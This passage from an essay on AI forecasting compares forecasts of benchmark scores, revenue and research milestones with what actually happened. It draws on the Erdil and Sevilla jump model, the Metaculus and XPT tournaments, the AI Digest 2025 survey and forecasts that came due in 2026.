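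Sempere also points out that ignoring rare events can help a forecaster's reputation. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, it takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. Forecasters who ignore the chance of sudden jumps on benchmarks may look good for the same reason.

### How often benchmarks jump

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, assembled the kind of reference class that the 2025 reply referred to. They collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021, so most of the data already existed when the contest opened. Their method came from speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. The improvement from one speedrunning record to the next tends to shrink in a regular way.

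Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement on a benchmark, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Erdil and Sevilla used log-odds instead, which for a score $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\Delta_t$ is the size of a benchmark's $t$-th improvement in these units, their model is

$$\ln \Delta_t = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon.$$

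Here $\alpha$ varies by benchmark, $\beta$ controls how fast improvements shrink, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The average $\alpha$ was −1.545, so a typical first improvement is $e^{-1.545}$, or about 0.21 units, which is roughly the step from 50% to 55%. With $\beta$ at −0.573, the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% when they assumed no improvement. They concluded that sudden large improvements were relatively unlikely but possible, and that jumps ten times the recent size happened about once in 50 improvements.

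Minerva's improvement on MATH was

$$\ln\frac{0.503}{0.497} - \ln\frac{0.069}{0.931} \approx 2.6 \text{ units,}$$

about 12 times a typical first improvement. In log-odds, it was as large as a jump from 50% to 93%. Erdil and Sevilla didn't apply their model to MATH, but their published estimates are enough to calculate what it implies for the first record after GPT-2's 6.9%.

| Next MATH record | Chance of a score at least this high |
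|---|---|
| 12.7% (the crowd's forecast for June 2022) | 16% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 50.3% (Minerva) | 2% |
| 80% | 0.6% |

The median for that next record is 8.4%, further from the result than the crowd's forecast. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because the calculation covers only one new record and several could have come within ten months.

The model does better than the crowd on the chance of a surprise. The crowd thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, whereas the model puts the chance of a single new record reaching that level at about 7%. That is close to the chance at which allowing for a jump starts to help in the earlier comparison of two forecasters. It still allows much less for a surprise than Owain Evans recommended in hindsight, since he would have given more than 5% to a score of 80%.

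There are two reasons to think 2% is too low for Minerva. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model only to benchmarks with at least four records, so it leaves out any benchmark that researchers solved in one or two jumps. The model also does not account for how good the existing record is, and on MATH that record came from a small, outdated system.

Even at 2%, the result doesn't refute the model. Across 254 benchmarks, it implies about four first improvements as large as Minerva's.

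### Whether forecasters usually expect too little

The larger Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned shows that forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto checked where each answer fell in the forecast distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, each tenth of the distribution should contain about the same number of answers. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions taken together.

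Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, but this may have been due to chance.

Prieto doubted that some of the overestimated quantities were good measures of AI progress. One set of questions used a ranking of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The lack of overall bias is therefore only modest evidence that people judge AI progress correctly. On benchmarks, the subject of the Berkeley contest, the Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress, as the Hypermind crowd had.

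According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the eventual MATH result a probability of 9.3%, and experts gave it 21.4%. For the MMLU result, superforecasters gave 7.2% and experts 25%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

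Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the website AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through social media and its mailing list (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI helped analyze the answers a year later.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
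|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
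| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median of all the forecasts for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions happened to balance. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the record from 2% to 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

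On Cybench, forecasters again started from a misleading record. The survey materials gave the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters instead overestimated progress. They expected the benchmark to saturate because scores often rise quickly once models start to do well.

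The respondents' uncertainty was more realistic than the Hypermind crowd's. Among those who gave 80% credible intervals, the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average, but those for revenue did so only 58% of the time. The respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, similar to the first round of the Berkeley contest, so an easier deadline can't explain the better results.

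The respondents were very different, however. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thought they were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Those who expected machines to reach that level by 2030 scored no better than the other respondents, even though optimists tend to do well in a year of rapid progress.

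The clearest case of forecasters expecting too much is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, estimated that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

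### Forecasts that came due in 2026

More recent forecasts have again mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

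The section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five. One reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved only one each, but that together the four had solved three different problems. Part of the apparent leap came from one model being able to do what several could already do separately, much as the Minerva and Chinchilla results together had implied a higher MMLU score than either lab had published.

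In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

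Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Several months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so two groups could have very different expectations for the same benchmark.

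The largest error in Todd's comparison concerned research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

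Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd found they were right. But superforecasters underestimated revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected the two companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

Todd traced some of his errors to thinking in percentage points. When benchmark scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so he should have expected larger gains in points as scores rose. The Hypermind crowd had avoided that mistake on MATH, but it greatly underestimated the growth rate.
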